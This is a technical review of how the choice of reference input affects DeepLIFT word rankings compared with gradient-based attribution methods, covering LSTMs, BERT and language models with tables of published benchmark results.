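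A filler can therefore be neutral at one length and not at another, so it makes sense to check the reference output for each text. What counts as neutral also depends on the model. BERTAgent's scale has a natural zero between positive and negative agency, but a topic classifier's class scores have no such zero. Adding 5 to every class score moves a reference output of 0 to 5 without changing any probability or DeepLIFT score. For a topic classifier, equal probabilities for all topics would be a better definition of neutral.

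Requiring a neutral reference output fixes the sum of the words' scores but not their ranking. In the two-word review, a filler of (0.4, −0.8) stands for mild praise and poor value for money. Placed at both positions, it adds 0.8 for praise and subtracts 0.8 for value, so the reference output is 0, the same as with an all-zero reference. DeepLIFT gives "superb" 0.67 and "cheap" 0.83 with this filler, but 1 and 0.5 with zeros. Both pairs add up to 1.5, but the ranking is reversed.

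### Familiarity to the model

A network isn't trained to behave sensibly on inputs unlike those in its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the mask token solves this problem in diffusion language models. Most language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they write one token after another. A *diffusion language model* instead starts from masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. It is trained on texts with anywhere from almost none to almost all of their tokens masked. The mask token thus comes to represent "no information at this position", and Madsen and colleagues use it as the reference for Integrated Gradients in their model Steerling-8B.

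Autoregressive models have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues do not consider zeros and padding a substitute, because these models were never trained to treat them as missing information. BERT is an intermediate case, since it was trained with the mask token but not on texts full of masks. Madsen and colleagues also cite earlier work that added masks during fine-tuning, which would make a mask reference more like the inputs an ordinary classifier was trained on.

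The argument from the model's training is stronger for the mask as a reference than for the path between the mask and the word. Training replaces whole tokens, so it never includes a point halfway between the embeddings of the mask and "brilliant", although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as a series of states from training. DeepLIFT would need only the two endpoints, the mask and the actual word.

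Liu and colleagues show how such a path can distort explanations of autoregressive models. They used Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference to explain why LLaMA-3.2 predicted the word "liberal" in a short text. The decisive clue was "Columbia", but the method assigned far too much importance to the first few tokens. When they examined the gradients about 1% of the way along the path from the reference, they found that these were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to *attention sinks*, which occur because language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text regardless of its content. Normalisation, which changes abruptly near zero, probably contributes too. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

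They also tested six models by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. A larger number means a better ranking:

| Model and task | Random order | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
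| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

Integrated Gradients did much worse than the simpler method in some models, equally well in others, and better in one case. The gap also depended on the test. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, it remained for LLaMA-3.2 3B but disappeared for Gemma-3 1B. They ranked tokens by the length of the contribution vector instead of its sum, so the figures don't apply directly to signed rankings. The results show that an unfamiliar path can spoil a ranking, but not that it always does.

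DeepLIFT doesn't follow a path, so it avoids the inputs just above zero, but it still runs the network on the reference. If the reference repeats a single filler and the model adds no position vectors to the embeddings, all positions have the same activations in every layer. Attention then produces the same output whichever positions it selects. DeepLIFT compares the attention in the actual text with this artificial state. Liu and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, so their results don't show how much this affects its rankings.

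### Reference activations from other runs

The comparison can start inside the network instead of at the embeddings. Two recent methods use internal activations from another run as the reference.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, explain BERT classifiers by comparing a text with training texts that score below 0.001 for the predicted class. For token i and class c,

score(i) = Σ_ℓ α_i^ℓ Σ_j (∂f_c/∂A_{i,j}^ℓ) × (A_{i,j}^ℓ − R_{i,j}^ℓ)

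where A is the token's activation in layer ℓ, R is the activation at the same position in the reference text, and α is the token's average attention. The subtraction is meant to remove features that different classes share. If an activation for "film" is 4 in both a negative review and a positive one, it adds nothing to the word's score. If an activation for "slow" is 3 in the negative review and the reference has 1 at that position, a difference of 2 remains.

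Contrast-CAT stores 30 references per class and calculates a set of word scores with each. For each set, it deletes the top-scoring words one by one. It then averages the sets whose deletions reduce the class probability the most. On four collections of reviews, references from other classes worked better than random ones, and references from the same class worked worst, which supports the idea of a contrasting reference. But the evaluation also measured the effect of deleting high-scoring words, so the method had selected its scores partly for doing well on this kind of test.

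Unlike DeepLIFT, Contrast-CAT multiplies the differences from the reference activations by ordinary gradients at the actual text and adds up the results from several layers. Its scores therefore need not sum to the difference in output, and saturation can still hide an important word.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, obtain their reference from the same conversation between prompt and model. At any step, a diffusion model has a prompt and a partly finished answer. The reference run masks the prompt but keeps the answer so far. The method then applies Integrated Gradients between the two runs' activations in a chosen layer. If F is the log-probability of the answer's tokens, the scores add up to

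F(answer, prompt) − F(answer, masked prompt)

This reference suits its purpose well because it isolates the effect of the prompt and uses the mask token in a model that has learned to work with masks. But beyond the embedding layer, activations at the answer's positions also depend on the prompt, so they can receive part of the total, which a ranking of only the prompt's words may leave out. The choice of layer matters too. For one prompt, the model correctly answered that "channel" has the same meaning in two sentences. The word "France" counted slightly against this answer in the earliest layers but supported it by the middle ones. DeepLIFT could use the same two runs without a path, although Aswal and Hudelot did not try this.

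### What to report

For Sarpong and Commey, dependence on the reference becomes a problem only if a study fails to state its reference or presents the resulting scores as the only correct ones. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report such scores. The second column applies it to DeepLIFT rankings of words:

| Item | Details for a DeepLIFT ranking |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The model, its training, and whether the scores explain a class score or a probability |
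| Features and display | Words or tokens, how the study combines word pieces, and signed or magnitude ranking |
| Reference | The filler or source of texts, the number of references, and which markers and positions stay the same |
| Meaning of absence | What replaces a missing word, including in deletion tests |
| Path or sampling | No path for DeepLIFT; for Deep-SHAP, how the study draws its sample |
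| Mathematical properties | Summation-to-delta, but not implementation invariance |
| Approximation | The gap between the summed scores and the output difference, random seeds, and variation between samples |
| Sanity checks | Whether the scores change after randomising the model's weights or training labels |
| Quality tests | At least one test of faithfulness and one of stability |
| Known failures | Problems that could affect this case, such as an unfamiliar reference |

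The checklist has no separate item for the rules that pass scores back through the network, even though the survey treats them as one of the main choices behind a method. For DeepLIFT, a study should also state the rule for nonlinear units, how products are handled and the software version, because each can change the ranking of the words.

Researchers can describe their reference briefly, such as "We replaced every word with the mask token, kept the start and end markers and all position vectors, and obtained a reference output of 0.04." If several references suit the question equally well, they can report the ranking for each. According to tangermeme, nobody really knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one.

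## Whether DeepLIFT ranks words better than gradients do

Researchers don't know which words a network used, so they test rankings indirectly. Some build texts in which the important words should be in a known place. Others remove the top-ranked words and measure how much the output changes. DeepLIFT clearly beat gradient × input in a large test with constructed texts, but did worse in a word-removal test.

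### Finding the right sentence

Poerner and colleagues trained topic classifiers on 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics) and sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews. They built five networks for each dataset: a convolutional network, an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler gated recurrent network) and two quasi-recurrent networks, which combine convolutions with gates.

After training the networks, Poerner and colleagues split the test documents into sentences, shuffled these and joined them ten at a time into *hybrid documents*. If a network assigns such a document to the motorcycle topic, it has probably relied on a sentence from a motorcycle post. An explanation method therefore scores a hit if the word it ranks highest for the predicted class comes from a sentence labelled with that class. They dropped documents whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences, which removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup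 hybrids and left about 3,000 per network.

DeepLIFT used the Rescale rule, with zero embeddings as the reference and gates treated as fixed weights. Integrated Gradients used the same reference and 50 steps. The methods were also tested on ordinary posts about medicine and electronics for which people had listed the relevant words. A method succeeds on a post if the word it ranks highest is on the list. After misclassified posts were dropped, between 137 and 150 remained for each network.

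The table gives the share of hits on newsgroup posts when each method explains the class score:

| Method | Hybrid, LSTM | Hybrid, convolutional | Human-marked, LSTM | Human-marked, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | .78 | .89 | .70 | .80 |
| LRP | .79 | .89 | .74 | .79 |
| Integrated Gradients | .60 | .89 | .21 | .80 |
| Gradient × input | .59 | .89 | .14 | .79 |
| Length of gradient | .25 | .79 | .07 | .74 |
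| Random word | .22 | .21 | .06 | .08 |

DeepLIFT ranks words much better than every gradient method on the LSTM, but only as well as gradient × input on the convolutional network. The tie makes sense because the convolutional network's ReLUs are linear whenever they are active, so the gradient at the actual text describes them well. Also, when the reference is zero embeddings, the reference activations come only from the biases, and subtracting them changes little.

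DeepLIFT's lead is small on the GRU too, at .82 to .79 on hybrid documents and .84 to .80 on human-marked posts. Poerner and colleagues suggest this is because a GRU's hidden activations, unlike an LSTM's memory, always stay between −1 and 1, where its S-shaped functions are close to straight lines.

The Yelp results are mixed. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT scored .94 and gradient × input scored .81. A random word scored .70, which is high because there are only two classes. On the convolutional network, DeepLIFT scored .87 and gradient × input scored .86. But when Poerner and colleagues applied gradient × input to the probability instead of the class score, its score rose from .86 to .95, well above DeepLIFT's.

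A word that raises both class scores equally gets no credit for the probability, but DeepLIFT explained a single score here. Subtracting each word's mean contribution over the classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, would have put it on the same footing:

C₁ − (C₁ + C₂)/2 = (C₁ − C₂)/2

On this network, the choice of output to explain mattered far more than the choice between DeepLIFT and gradient × input. The direction of the effect varies, though. On the convolutional network for newsgroups, gradient × input did worse with the probability, at .81 compared with .89.

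### Finding the subject of a verb

A classifier can often recognise a topic from a few words, so Poerner and colleagues added a second test in which the network has to connect words that are far apart. They cut Wikipedia sentences off just before a verb and trained networks to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the verb has to agree with "link", so a good method should rank "link" first. They used the four gated architectures but no convolutional network.

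These are the shares of sentences in which the subject ranked first, among about 1.4 million that the networks got right:

| Method | GRU | Quasi-GRU | LSTM | Quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | .91 | .90 | .85 | .91 |
| LRP | .90 | .90 | .86 | .91 |
| Integrated Gradients | .90 | .87 | .78 | .84 |
| Gradient × input | .81 | .62 | .73 | .56 |
| Always the last word | .66 | .67 | .66 | .67 |
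| Random word | .27 | .27 | .27 | .27 |

On the two quasi-recurrent networks, gradient × input did worse than always choosing the last word before the verb. Integrated Gradients came much closer to DeepLIFT here than on newsgroup posts.

The networks predicted the wrong grammatical number in about 20,000 sentences. For these, an explanation should point to the word that caused the error, so a hit required a noun with the number the network had predicted. DeepLIFT found one in 52% to 63% of these sentences, compared with 34% to 46% for gradient × input and about 12% for a random choice. This test is probably closer to how people use explanations, since they often want to know why a model made a mistake.

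Both tests can count a reasonable choice of word as wrong. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural even though it isn't a noun. Poerner and colleagues argue that such cases make the absolute numbers less reliable without favouring any one method. A larger limitation for word rankings is that both tests score only the top-ranked word, so two methods could tie on hybrid documents and still rank all the other words differently.

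### Did the reference make the difference?

LRP, which does not run the network on a reference, did as well as DeepLIFT. Their scores differed by at most .04 across all 15 combinations of network and data in the topic and sentiment tests and the four networks in the subject test. Subtracting reference activations therefore can't explain DeepLIFT's lead over gradients in these experiments.

LRP and DeepLIFT give the same result when DeepLIFT's reference is zero, the network has no biases, and its nonlinear functions all pass through zero. LRP therefore in effect uses a reference of zero. In such a network, both methods use each nonlinear function's average slope between zero and its input, whereas a gradient uses the slope at the input. For example, the tanh function that an LSTM applies to its memory has a slope of only 0.01 at z = 3, but its average slope from zero is 0.33, so LRP and DeepLIFT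 pass back about 34 times as much as a gradient does.

Saturation of this kind is one possible reason for the gap on the LSTM. But Integrated Gradients also averages slopes along the path from zero to the input, and it scored only .60 on hybrid documents and .21 on human-marked posts. Poerner and colleagues had expected it to do better, and suggest that 50 steps may have been too few.

The other possible explanation is that DeepLIFT and LRP held the gates fixed in the backward pass, while both gradient methods let credit flow through them. Another method in the study, *cell decomposition*, supports this explanation. It measures how much each word adds to the part of the memory that survives to the end of the text, using the later gates at their actual values. It scored .77 on the LSTM's hybrid documents and .72 on the human-marked posts, close to DeepLIFT and LRP.

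The evidence so far lacks a test of gradient × input with the gates held fixed. If that method did as well as DeepLIFT on the LSTM, the treatment of gates would explain DeepLIFT's whole lead. If its score stayed near .59, the average slopes would explain the lead instead. The existing evidence leans towards the gates, at least for newsgroup posts.

Poerner and colleagues' own method, LIMSSE, also competed strongly with DeepLIFT, and it needs no access to the inside of the network. It classifies 3,000 random snippets of up to six words from a text and fits a linear model to the results. LIMSSE beat DeepLIFT .83 to .78 on the LSTM's newsgroup hybrids. In the subject test it reached only .67 on the LSTM, because a six-word snippet often doesn't contain both the subject and the words just before the verb.

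### A deletion test with the opposite result

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tested DeepLIFT on an LSTM that classified IMDb film reviews with 87.3% accuracy. They removed the words in each review one at a time, in order of score, by setting their embeddings to zero, and tracked the output. They did this once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. If a signed ranking is good, the output should fall quickly when the top words are removed first and rise when the bottom words are removed first.

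DeepLIFT performed "sensibly worse" than Integrated Gradients on this network. Poerner and colleagues read the published curves as showing that gradient × input was among the best methods and that DeepLIFT, LRP and the size of the gradient did worse.

The type of task can't explain the contradiction. The Yelp test also used an LSTM to classify reviews as positive or negative, and DeepLIFT scored .94 there, compared with .81 for gradient × input.

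A more likely explanation is the version of DeepLIFT that Ancona and colleagues used. It sent contributions through the gates using the ordinary derivative of each product, which counts the shared part of a change twice. Gradient × input uses the same derivative, but it often sends little credit through a gate. For example, if a gate's input is 0 on the reference and 4 on the text, gradient × input uses the sigmoid's slope at 4, which is 0.018, while DeepLIFT uses the Rescale multiplier, which is 0.12, about seven times as large. DeepLIFT therefore sends much more credit through the gate, and the double counting causes a larger error. An LSTM also applies its gates at every word, so the error can build up over a review of up to 500 words.

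The comparison could also depend on the design of the test. In the earlier review "boring at first, but brilliant", "but" closes a gate, which leaves only −0.2 of the complaint in memory. Setting the embedding of "but" to zero opens the gate again, so the memory goes to −1.8 and the positive score drops by 1.6. A method therefore does better on a deletion test if it ranks "but" highly. The fixed-weight version of DeepLIFT would do worse because it gives "but" a score of zero.

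On hybrid documents, the same mistake doesn't lower the score, because "But" and "brilliant" are in the same sentence and either one counts as a hit. So fixed gates may suit Poerner and colleagues' tests better than they would suit a deletion test. Neither group ran its version of DeepLIFT through the other's test. Doing so would show how much of the contradiction comes from the gates and how much from the test design.

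Ancona and colleagues also point out that their deletion test favours *occlusion*, which scores each word by setting its embedding to zero and recording the change, because the first step of the test does the same thing. In their experiments, occlusion was good at finding the few most important features, but some other methods overtook it once many features had been removed, because it removes only one feature at a time.

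### The replacement is a reference too

A tester can remove a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a filler, such as a zero embedding or a padding token. Deleting the word moves the later words forward and can leave an ungrammatical sentence. A filler keeps the other words in position, but the test then measures how much the output changes when the filler replaces the word, so the filler is itself a reference.

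A linear model shows how closely the two are linked. If word t has embedding e_t and weights w_t, replacing it with the filler r lowers the output by

w_t · (e_t − r)

This equals DeepLIFT's score for the word when r is the reference. Each reference therefore gives the best possible ranking for a deletion test that uses that reference as its filler. In the earlier example of a title word and a body word, changing the filler from 0 to 2 reverses which word's removal lowers the output more.

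In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a linear model, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are all optimal in a deletion test that replaces features with zero. If the test instead adds random noise to each feature, the plain gradient is optimal, because the change in output depends only on the weight. The best method for the same model can therefore differ between tests without either result being wrong.

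They found the same problem in deep networks for images. They ranked more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs, using replacements such as zeros, average values, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed considerably with the replacement, for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so someone could favor a particular method by choosing the replacement that suited it.

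An *insertion test* does the reverse, starting from an image made up only of the replacement and adding the top-ranked pixels first. The order of the methods was more stable in this test, but Picard and colleagues don't consider that a reason to trust it. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still very unlike the network's training data. The test may mostly reward methods that make the image resemble that data as soon as possible.

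They also found that replacements that removed more information tended to make the image less familiar to the network. Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve this trade-off, because the model can put the evidence back. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow. In a review, a language model could likewise replace "a brilliant film" with "a wonderful film".

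None of these experiments used text, but the linear argument applies to embeddings too, and it helps narrow down the disagreement about LSTMs. Ancona and colleagues replaced words with zeros, and DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input all compare the text with zeros. Using zeros gave none of the three an obvious advantage over the others, so it probably didn't cause DeepLIFT's poor result, though it may have put the plain gradient at a disadvantage.

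### Language models under two ways of removing words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, examined the choice of replacement in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared a gradient method with *attention scores*, which rank tokens by how much attention the model gives them, but they did not test DeepLIFT.

The test keeps the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, removes the rest and measures how much of the original prediction remains. It then does the same with 50 random sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the percentage of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the method's set does, so 50% is no better than chance.

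They removed tokens in two ways. *Deletion* cuts them out, so "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" might become "gorgeous seductive". *Retrieval infill* replaces them with random tokens from other texts, after filtering out words that would reveal the answer. This might produce "gorgeous a seductive an". In this example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" have a win rate of 92% under deletion and 68% under infill.

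The choice could reverse the order of the two methods, as these win rates show:

| Model and task | Way of removing tokens | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, logical relation of two sentences | Deletion | 86.4 | 83.7 |
| | Retrieval infill | 42.6 | 83.4 |
| GPT-2, sentiment of short texts | Deletion | 59.8 | 52.8 |
| | Unknown-word token | 12.9 | 22.0 |
| | Padding token | 13.4 | 21.6 |

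For Llama 3.2, attention does slightly better than the gradient when words are deleted but worse than chance when they are replaced with fillers, while the gradient's score hardly changes. For GPT-2, which was tested on only 100 examples, both methods do far worse than chance with fillers. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to the model's degenerate output on such texts.

Most cases were less extreme. A win rate of at least 55% counted as positive evidence, and changing from deletion to infill moved 5 of the 28 attention results across that threshold. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts. Infill gave the higher rate for most models on long film reviews, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little that resembles a review. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two ways of removing tokens and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty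 about the explanation.

Under deletion, the gradient had a win rate below 50% against the random sets in 14 of its 28 combinations of model and task. In one review, it gave the top score to the word "a" and ignored "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive". Beating a gradient method on some of these models is therefore weak evidence that DeepLIFT ranks words well, and a comparison between the two should always include a random ranking, as Poerner and colleagues' tests did.

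A smaller experiment on BERT included one method with a reference, Integrated Gradients, which did not always rank words better than the gradient did. On short film-review sentences, its top tokens preserved more of the prediction than the gradient's, with scores of 0.49 and 0.39. On full-length IMDb reviews, they preserved much less, with a score of 0.15 compared with 0.52 for the gradient.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether faithful explanations resemble human ones. They used sentence pairs in which people had marked the important words. The explanations' overlap with these words had almost no correlation with the win rate (between −0.04 and 0.04 for all three models). This is a reason to give less weight to DeepLIFT's .70 on human-marked posts than to its results on hybrid documents, which don't depend on human judgement.

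### DeepLIFT's place in a newer benchmark

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, tested DeepLIFT on newer text models. Their main aim was to train a network that produces explanations directly, and they compared it with eight existing methods on text. They used IMDb reviews and AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, and trained an LSTM and a transformer on each. Ten measures of faithfulness each produced a ranking of the nine methods. These are the average ranks of four of them, where 1 is best and 9 is worst:

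| Data and network | DeepLIFT | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, LSTM | 6.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| IMDb, transformer | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| AG News, LSTM | 7.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| AG News, transformer | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2.7 |

DeepLIFT finished in the bottom three in all four cases, and last on AG News with the LSTM. The plain gradient was ahead of it each time, although by only 0.1 in one case. The text benchmark did not include gradient × input, so it doesn't repeat the comparison from Poerner and colleagues' study.

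The ten measures overlap, so their average is less reliable than it may look. Four of them remove tokens from the top of the ranking and record how the prediction changes, and two of these give almost the same number for every method. If a method does badly in deletion tests, this counts against it four times. On the IMDb transformer, the deletion score was 0.60 for DeepLIFT and 0.36 for the plain gradient, where lower is better. In the insertion test, DeepLIFT did slightly better than the plain gradient in all four cases, for example scoring 0.80 against 0.77 on the same transformer.

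The signs of the scores may also matter. Guo and colleagues define an explanation as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, so DeepLIFT's positive and negative contributions have to be converted to that scale. Taking absolute values would rank words that count strongly against the class near the top, whereas shifting the scores would keep them at the bottom. The two conversions can give very different results in a deletion test.

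It is also unclear what "DeepLIFT" computed in these experiments. Guo and colleagues used a reference of zeros and a stabilising constant of 10⁻⁹, and they took at least their image methods from Captum. If the text experiments also used Captum with PyTorch's built-in LSTM, whose gates Captum cannot access, the scores would be close to gradient × input. For a transformer, the scores would depend on whether that version of Captum had rules for attention.

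Some of the published numbers are also odd. On AG News, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient differ by no more than 0.005 on any of the ten measures for either network. Two methods that score words so differently should not normally agree that closely. For images, the same table appears under two different combinations of data and network. The text tables have no such duplicates, and their average ranks match the summary.

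The benchmark is still evidence that DeepLIFT does not always beat gradients on text. DeepLIFT's weak results may come from the software settings and the choice of measures, but many users will have similar settings. DeepLIFT did keep its speed advantage, taking 0.8 milliseconds per text on the AG News transformer, compared with 58 for Integrated Gradients with 20 steps.

### Transformers without a reference

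Research on explaining transformers has partly moved on to methods that have no reference. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares five of these methods on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, using a newer version of the test that looks for the subject of a verb. Each method explains the difference between the model's scores for the two forms of the verb, such as "is" and "are", and the test measures how much of the positive credit goes to the subject. This takes the whole distribution of credit into account, while Poerner and colleagues looked only at the top word.

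Two of the five methods are the gradient's size and gradient × input. The other three divide up the output score:

- *LRP* treats the attention weights as constants, so all the credit for a product goes to the value that the weight multiplies.
- *AttnLRP* divides the credit for each product equally between the attention weight and the value.
- *ALTI-Logit* also holds the attention weights constant. It traces credit back to the words only through the attention layers and leaves the contributions of the other layers undivided. Arras and colleagues adapted it to LLaMA-3 but not to BERT, whose normalisation comes at a different point.

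They left out Integrated Gradients partly because it requires a reference, and users normally have no correct answer to help them choose one. This is also a fair objection to DeepLIFT. But the verb test makes its own comparison, between outputs instead of inputs. Asking why the model prefers "is" to "are" removes credit from words that make both forms more likely, much like the correction for two-class sentiment.

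Doing without a reference also means that a method has to make some assumption about what an attention weight would otherwise have been. In the earlier example of an attention weight that rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and a value that rose from 0 to 2, the methods divide the product of 1.8 as follows:

| Method | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0 | 1.8 |
| AttnLRP | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepLIFT with a symmetric split | 0.4 | 1.4 |

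AttnLRP divides credit equally between the attention weight and the value, as the symmetric split would if both reference activations were zero. Zero is a reasonable reference for the value, but an attention weight is rarely zero on a reference input. Even if all the attention scores are equal, the softmax gives every position the same positive weight. Because of this, AttnLRP can lose part of the credit when it applies gradient × input at the softmax, and Arras and colleagues compare the loss to the effect of a bias. DeepLIFT would subtract the equal weights from the reference run.

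Adding DeepLIFT with the symmetric split to this comparison would be a good test of reference activations in transformers. Its rule for products is very close to AttnLRP's, so a difference in their results would be better evidence of the reference's effect than the comparison with gradient × input on an LSTM.

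## How much word rankings change when the reference changes

No study appears to have measured how far words move in the ranking when only DeepLIFT's reference changes. A simple experiment would be to run DeepLIFT twice on the same texts and model, for example with masks and then with padding as the reference, and compare the two rankings.

The most relevant evidence comes from a study that ran both DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that uses many references, on text. Tests that changed the reference of Integrated Gradients on text are less relevant, and tests of DeepLIFT and a close relative on images and tables are the least relevant.

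### DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP on text

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured how well explanation methods agree when they rank the tokens in a text. They used a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Two of their five datasets contain film reviews: SST-2 has single sentences and IMDb has longer texts. The other three, MultiNLI, SNLI and Quora, contain pairs of sentences or questions. They applied the methods to 500 random test examples from each dataset.

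They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A τ of .87 means that the rankings agree on about 93% of pairs, and a τ of .05 means about 52%, hardly more than chance.

The τ between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP would be the most useful number here, because the two methods differ only in their references. Neely and colleagues left this pair out because the similarity of the algorithms biases the comparison. But they did compare each method with Integrated Gradients:

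| Dataset | DeepLIFT, BiLSTM | Deep-SHAP, BiLSTM | DeepLIFT, DistilBERT | Deep-SHAP, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | .87 | .81 | .05 | .04 |
| IMDb | .73 | .70 | .14 | .11 |
| MultiNLI | .50 | .40 | .22 | .18 |
| Quora | .29 | .24 | .06 | .05 |
| SNLI | .25 | .22 | .10 | .09 |

These numbers limit how far apart DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP can be. On SST-2 with the BiLSTM, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients disagree on 6.6% of pairs, and Deep-SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree on 9.7%. DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP can only disagree on a pair if one of them also disagrees with Integrated Gradients, so they disagree on at most 16.3% of pairs. They must also disagree on at least 9.7 − 6.6 = 3.1%. If a and b are the two methods' τ values with Integrated Gradients, and ties are rare, then

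a + b − 1 ≤ τ(DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP) ≤ 1 − |a − b|

For the BiLSTM, this gives a range of .67 to .94 on SST-2 and .44 to .97 on IMDb, so the ranking of words in short reviews stayed mostly the same. For DistilBERT, the ranges are too wide to be useful (−.91 to .99 on SST-2).

It is also unclear which references Deep-SHAP used. Neely and colleagues write that they used the padding token "where applicable". The description of their software, *Court of XAI* by sfschouten, names Captum as the source of the methods but does not list Deep-SHAP's references, which Captum users choose themselves. If all the references had consisted of padding, Deep-SHAP would have given the same scores as DeepLIFT. The two methods' results differ, so at least some references probably differed from padding, but it is unknown by how much.

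On DistilBERT, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients produce word rankings that hardly agree, even though both probably used padding as the reference. Changing the method can therefore reorder the words almost completely, even with the same reference. Part of the disagreement may arise because the software lacks rules for attention.

### Agreement and quality

Neely and colleagues responded to an earlier argument that attention weights do not explain a prediction because they rank words differently from other methods. They found that newer methods hardly agree with each other either, with an average τ of .35 on the BiLSTM and .09 on DistilBERT. If a good method were one that came close to a single correct ranking, at most one of these methods could be good.

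Neely and colleagues take more seriously than the earlier work did the possibility that a ranking may capture only a small part of what a model does, in which case several different rankings could all be faithful. They conclude that rank correlation doesn't measure the quality of an explanation.

The same goes for references. Rankings based on different references make different comparisons, so a low τ between them doesn't make either one wrong.

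High agreement doesn't prove much either, because two runs of DeepLIFT with different references use the same rules and software. If the software handles attention badly, both runs can make the same mistake and agree closely. By contrast, Neely and colleagues think that when methods with mostly unrelated algorithms agree, shared mistakes are unlikely to be the reason.

Kendall's τ also gives every pair of words the same weight, although most readers only look at the top of a list. A text of 20 words has 190 pairs, and 136 of them involve only the 17 words below the top three. Suppose a new reference leaves the top three words in place and shuffles the rest at random. About half of the 136 pairs then change order, which gives

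τ = (122 − 68) / 190 = .28

A reader interested in the three most important words would see no change. *Court of XAI* therefore also includes versions of τ that count only the top tokens or give them more weight.

### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues changed the reference of Integrated Gradients in texts where they knew which words mattered. They trained BERT and an LSTM on SST-2, IMDb and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with examples containing planted tokens that decided the label.

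They planted tokens in three ways:

- *One word:* the token #0 or #1 gives the label by itself.
- *Word in context:* #0 or #1 gives the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- *Ordered pair:* both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first gives the label.

To check that the networks had learned these rules, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts that all contained planted tokens. The networks got at least 99.7% of the labels right. Networks trained on the original data got 50%, so the other words in these texts did not help predict the label.

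A faithful method should rank the planted tokens at the top. If a text contains k planted tokens, its *precision* is

(planted tokens among the top k) / k

averaged over all test texts. With one planted word, precision is simply the share of texts in which that word ranks first. With two, a method that puts only one of them in the top two scores .5 for that text.

These are the results for BERT when Integrated Gradients explains the class score. The last column ranks words by the length of their gradient:

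| Data and planted words | Zeros | Masks | Padding | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, one word | .29 | .71 | .79 | .99 |
| SST-2, word in context | .58 | .58 | .27 | .99 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | .31 | .71 | .14 | 1.00 |
| IMDb, one word | .59 | .99 | .28 | .99 |
| IMDb, word in context | .35 | .62 | .47 | .87 |
| IMDb, ordered pair | .50 | .61 | .27 | .96 |
| Toxicity, one word | .41 | .69 | .36 | .99 |
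| Toxicity, word in context | .43 | .50 | .46 | .99 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | .47 | .47 | .18 | 1.00 |

Changing the reference often changed the top-ranked word. On SST-2 with one planted word, that word ranked first in 79% of texts with a padding reference and 29% with a zero reference, so the top word differed in at least half of the texts. On IMDb, the top word differed between mask and padding references in at least 71% of texts.

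No reference was best in every test, though masks came first or tied for first in eight of the nine. With one planted word, padding did best on SST-2 but worst on IMDb. Bastings and colleagues trained and tested each network only once, so the smaller differences may not appear in another run.

With zeros as the reference, Integrated Gradients had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine tests. This fits the earlier explanation that layer normalisation removes most of the variation along the path from zero. That problem does not necessarily affect DeepLIFT.

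On the LSTM, the choice of reference made almost no difference when one word was planted, with precision of at least .99 for zeros, unknown-word tokens and padding. But this was an easy test, and the differences were larger with two planted words. For ordered pairs in the toxicity data, the score was .95 with zeros, .78 with unknown-word tokens and .67 with padding.

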